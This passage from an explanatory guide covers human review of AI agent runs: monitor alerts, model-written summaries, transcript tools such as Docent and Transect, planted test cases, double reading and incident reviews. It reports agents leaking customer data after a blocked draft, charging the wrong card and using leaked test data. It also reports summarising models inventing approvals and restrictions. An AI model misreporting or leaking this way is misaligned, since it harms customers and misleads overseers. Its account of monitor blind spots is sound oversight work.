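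Those summaries were written for other agents, not reviewers, and the AI readers who confirmed the errors read only summaries that fixed rules had flagged, so they may have missed some errors. But if 1.3% of the summaries for monitor B's 1,070 alerts had the same fault, reviewers would see about 14 invented permissions a month, each of which could lead them to close a real alert.

Clearer instructions can reduce such errors. Many of the invented restrictions resulted from a vague line in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a line explaining where requirements come from, and the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

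A company can keep invented approvals off its review page by using ordinary software, not a model, to copy the approver, the verdict and the policy version from the action record. The model should summarise only details that have no field in the record, such as what the email was about.

#### Linking each statement to its record

Every sentence the model writes should link to the transcript passage it came from. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at government institutes, METR and elsewhere, reports that models sometimes claim to find things that clearly aren't in a transcript. Making the model cite the passage, for example by line number, reduces these false claims and gives the reviewer a passage to check.

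Software can confirm that the cited span exists and contains the quoted words, but it can't easily confirm that those words support the sentence. Suppose the summary reads "Employee 311 checked the recipients and approved the email", with a link to the approval. The link is valid and the approval is real, but nothing in the record shows that she checked the recipients.

Statements that something is absent are harder still, because the summary has no passage to cite for "the email contains no other customer's data". It could instead list what the model compared, such as the email and three customer records, so that the reviewer can see whether the model left anything out.

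Many tools turn the trace into a structured report, then write a summary from the report. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) distinguishes a summary's faithfulness to the report from its faithfulness to the trace. A summary can match the report perfectly and still mislead if the report left out the blocked draft. In that paper, only human evaluators directly judged whether summaries were faithful to the trace, and only for some of the runs.

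### Tools for reading transcripts

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is one of the best-known tools for this work. It answers a user's question about a collection of runs with a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of step in this process. Query steps select or count records and give the same answer every time. Reading steps send text to a language model, and the user can make them wait for her approval before they run.

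For the company's leaks, a plan might have four steps:

1. A query selects the 2,000 runs with an email after a blocked draft.
2. A model reads each run and describes in a sentence or two how the draft changed.
3. A query collects the 2,000 descriptions.
4. A model sorts them into five to ten groups.

The reviewer could then read a few runs from each group instead of 2,000 runs in no particular order. But, as Transluce's *Docent Agent* points out, a step can cite only what it received directly. Step 4 received descriptions, so its citations lead to descriptions, and the reviewer has to follow a second link to reach the runs. If she stops at the first link, she is checking one model's text against another's rather than against the runs.

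Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, checked Docent's results by hand. They had run agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used Docent on four of these, with GPT-5 as the reader. It helped them discover that one agent had access to leaked test data, and that agents booking flights sometimes charged the wrong credit card. They then reviewed samples of flagged runs:

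| Benchmark | Behaviour flagged | Runs checked | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | Broke an instruction | 49 | 87% |
| TAU-bench (airline service) | Broke an instruction | 36 | 94% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | Verified its own work | 31 | 100% |

By the rule of three, even the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how many cases Docent missed, because finding them would have meant reading long transcripts in full.

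The figures also come from very common behaviour. On AssistantBench, Docent flagged 45% of successful runs and 67% of failed ones for breaking an instruction. If 13% of those flags were wrong, at least 6% of all the runs had a false flag. At that rate, the company would get about 58,000 false alarms a month. Docent is much better suited to explaining a few thousand suspicious runs than to finding 100 leaks in a million runs.

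A very long run can be too much to read, so reviewers need a different kind of tool. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software that puts a run's events, token use and model-written labels on a single timeline, with a link from each label to its source. In its example, an agent used almost 13 million tokens on a research paper, launched helper agents 79 times and received 57 messages from a human operator. The timeline shows that the run began with a long struggle over permissions, and that most of the tokens went into writing and reviewing the manuscript.

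A model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement doesn't make a label right, since a model can repeat the same mistake five times. They didn't compare the labels with those of human experts. They also warn against reading much into a missing label. Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising", which could mean that the agent formed few hypotheses, or that the labelling model overlooked them because each output could have only one label.

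The label on each helper agent describes what the main agent asked it to do, which may differ from what it did. A reviewer who sees "checks for private data" on a timeline shouldn't conclude that the check took place.

### Testing whether review works

None of these evaluations measured whether people with the tool found more failures than people without it. A company can measure this for its own reviewers in several ways.

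#### Planted cases

The company can adapt threat image projection, the airport method of adding pictures of prohibited items to X-rays of real bags. It could copy a harmless run, add another customer's account number to the records and the email, and put the copy in the review queue. When the reviewer reports the leak or closes the case, the page shows her a notice that it was a test.

The copies should exist only in the queue, because an auditor who later found one in the audit trail might mistake it for a real leak. The page should also reveal the test before the reviewer warns a customer about the supposed leak.

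There is good evidence that planted cases can measure performance, since they revealed that the hit rate of hurried airport screeners was falling. The evidence that they improve performance is weaker. Gains in laboratory searches came with more false alarms, and a breast-screening comparison found no advantage over having two people read each image.

A month of planted cases also gives only a rough estimate of the hit rate. If reviewers find 48 of 60, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 88%. After a year, with 720 cases, the uncertainty shrinks to about three percentage points either way.

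People can plant only the faults they have thought of, and adding more cases does not fix this limitation. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. If every planted leak is an account number in the last paragraph, for example, they will look there first. The company should base its cases on leaks it discovered through complaints, vary them, and have someone outside the review team write them.

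#### Double reading

Two people reading the same alerts without seeing each other's verdicts can catch each other's misses, and their overlap gives an estimate of what both missed. If the first finds $n_1$ leaks, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

Suppose monitor B's alerts contain 70 leaks and each reader finds 56. If their misses are unrelated, they will have about 45 leaks in common, and the formula gives 56 × 56 / 45, or about 70. But some leaks are hard for everyone to find, so the readers may miss many of the same ones. If they have 52 in common, the estimate is only 60, and the company would think it had found nearly everything when ten leaks were still missing.

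Double reading also shows where the rules are unclear. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compared four checks of whether 50 airline-service tasks were faulty. The researchers' manual check agreed with one from Amazon AGI on 82% of the tasks and with GPT-5 on 72%. Coin flips would have agreed on about half. When two reviewers disagree about an email between spouses who share an account, the reason may be that the company hasn't decided whether such an email counts as a leak.

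Reading everything twice takes a lot of time, but a second look at dismissed alerts can be worth the hours. If the first reader finds 56 of the 70 leaks, 14 remain among 1,014 dismissed alerts. Rereading them all would take about 85 hours. A second reader who finds half of the 14 would need 12 hours per extra leak, compared with 30 for switching to monitor A.

#### Time and changes

Time per case is easy to record but a poor measure of quality, as employee 311's six minutes on draft 2 show. A record of what the reviewer opened is more informative. If she closed an alert about customer data without opening the customer records, she can't have compared them with the email.

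The share of alerts that lead to a change shows whether anyone acts on what reviewers find. A change might be a new rule, a corrected approval screen, or the removal of customer C's complaint. Suppose reviewers confirm 56 leaks in a month and trace them to nine causes. The review is working if the company fixes seven of them. If it fixes none, the same leaks will return in December, and reviewers will reasonably wonder whether their work is worthwhile. Counting causes is better than counting alerts, because a single complaint may cause 12 leaks. The figure shouldn't become a target, though, or people will make trivial changes to raise it.

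### A month of 160 hours

Suppose two employees each spend half their working time on review, for a total of 160 hours a month. They could divide it like this:

| Work | Cases | Time per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from monitor B | 1,070 | 5 minutes | 89 |
| Second reading of dismissed alerts | 100 | 5 minutes | 8 |
| Random runs that the monitor passed | 1,200 | 1 minute | 20 |
| Reading planted cases | 60 | 5 minutes | 5 |
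| Writing planted cases (by a colleague) | 60 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Incident reviews | 2 | 6 hours | 12 |
| Improving the monitor and the records | | | 10 |
| Total | | | 154 |

At a hit rate of 80%, the reviewers would find about 56 leaks among the alerts, and the second reading would find about one more. The random runs will usually turn up nothing. A month without a leak in those runs shows only that fewer than 0.25% of the runs the monitor passed contain one. A year without a leak lowers that limit to about 0.02%, which would still allow some 200 leaks a month. These 20 hours guard against a large failure that the monitor can't detect.

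The planted cases also raise the share of cases in the first reading that contain a leak from about 3% to almost 6%, which may slightly reduce the number of leaks reviewers miss.

The plan has only six spare hours, so it fails as soon as the number of alerts rises. With 50% more alerts, the work would take 199 hours. Reviewers would be tempted to drop the random runs and the planted cases, because nobody is waiting for the results. But those are the only parts that show what the monitor and the reviewers are missing. Fixing the hours for each kind of work in advance would be safer. If there are too many alerts, the company can raise the alert threshold, or have reviewers read a random share of the least suspicious alerts and record the selection probability.

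### Incident reviews that add fields

Reviewers will keep meeting cases they can't settle because the record lacks something. The review page should include "can't tell" as a verdict, with a box for what was missing. If 25 alerts in a month get that verdict because nobody could see whether customer B had agreed to share an account, the company knows to add a field for that agreement before an incident exposes the gap.

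For serious cases, Google's site reliability engineers write a blameless postmortem, an account of what went wrong that assumes everyone acted sensibly on the information they had. The aim is to get honest accounts. If employee 311 expects punishment, she will say that she read the draft carefully, but otherwise she may say that she approves 40 emails a day and reads only the first two lines, which is a problem the company can address.

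An audit has to establish who was responsible, but it can use the same records as an incident review if the company keeps their purposes separate. The auditor determines that employee 311 approved the email. The incident review is for working out why approving it looked reasonable at 14:08 and what would have made the leak obvious. Planted cases need the same separation, because if a manager uses the scores to discipline people, reviewers will put their effort into spotting the tests.

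For the leaked email, the review might produce a list like this:

| What nobody could establish | Change to the record |
|---|---|
| Whether employee 311 compared the draft with the customer records | Log which records the approver opened |
| Whether version 12 of the rule covered numbers written as words | Store the text of each version, not only its number |
| Whether the leaks began with a new model | Record the name and version of the model that answered |
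| Whether customer B had agreed to share an account | Link to the consent |

Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording incidents in the trail, including when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what they still had to do. An auditor can then check months later whether the company made the changes it promised. Pilditch and colleagues similarly suggest that if a test run's transcript doesn't record a tool failure, developers should add such failures to future logs so that reviewers can see how the agent behaved afterwards.

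Google first gave Dapper separate indexes for machines and services, then merged them when it found that hardly anyone searched by machine alone. A company can likewise stop indexing a field that nobody searches, while still storing it for the rare case that needs it.

Once the new fields are in place, the leaked email makes a good planted case. The company can rebuild it with different customers and give it to a reviewer who took no part in the incident review. If she still can't find out within five minutes what the approver opened, the field may well be in the record but missing from her page.
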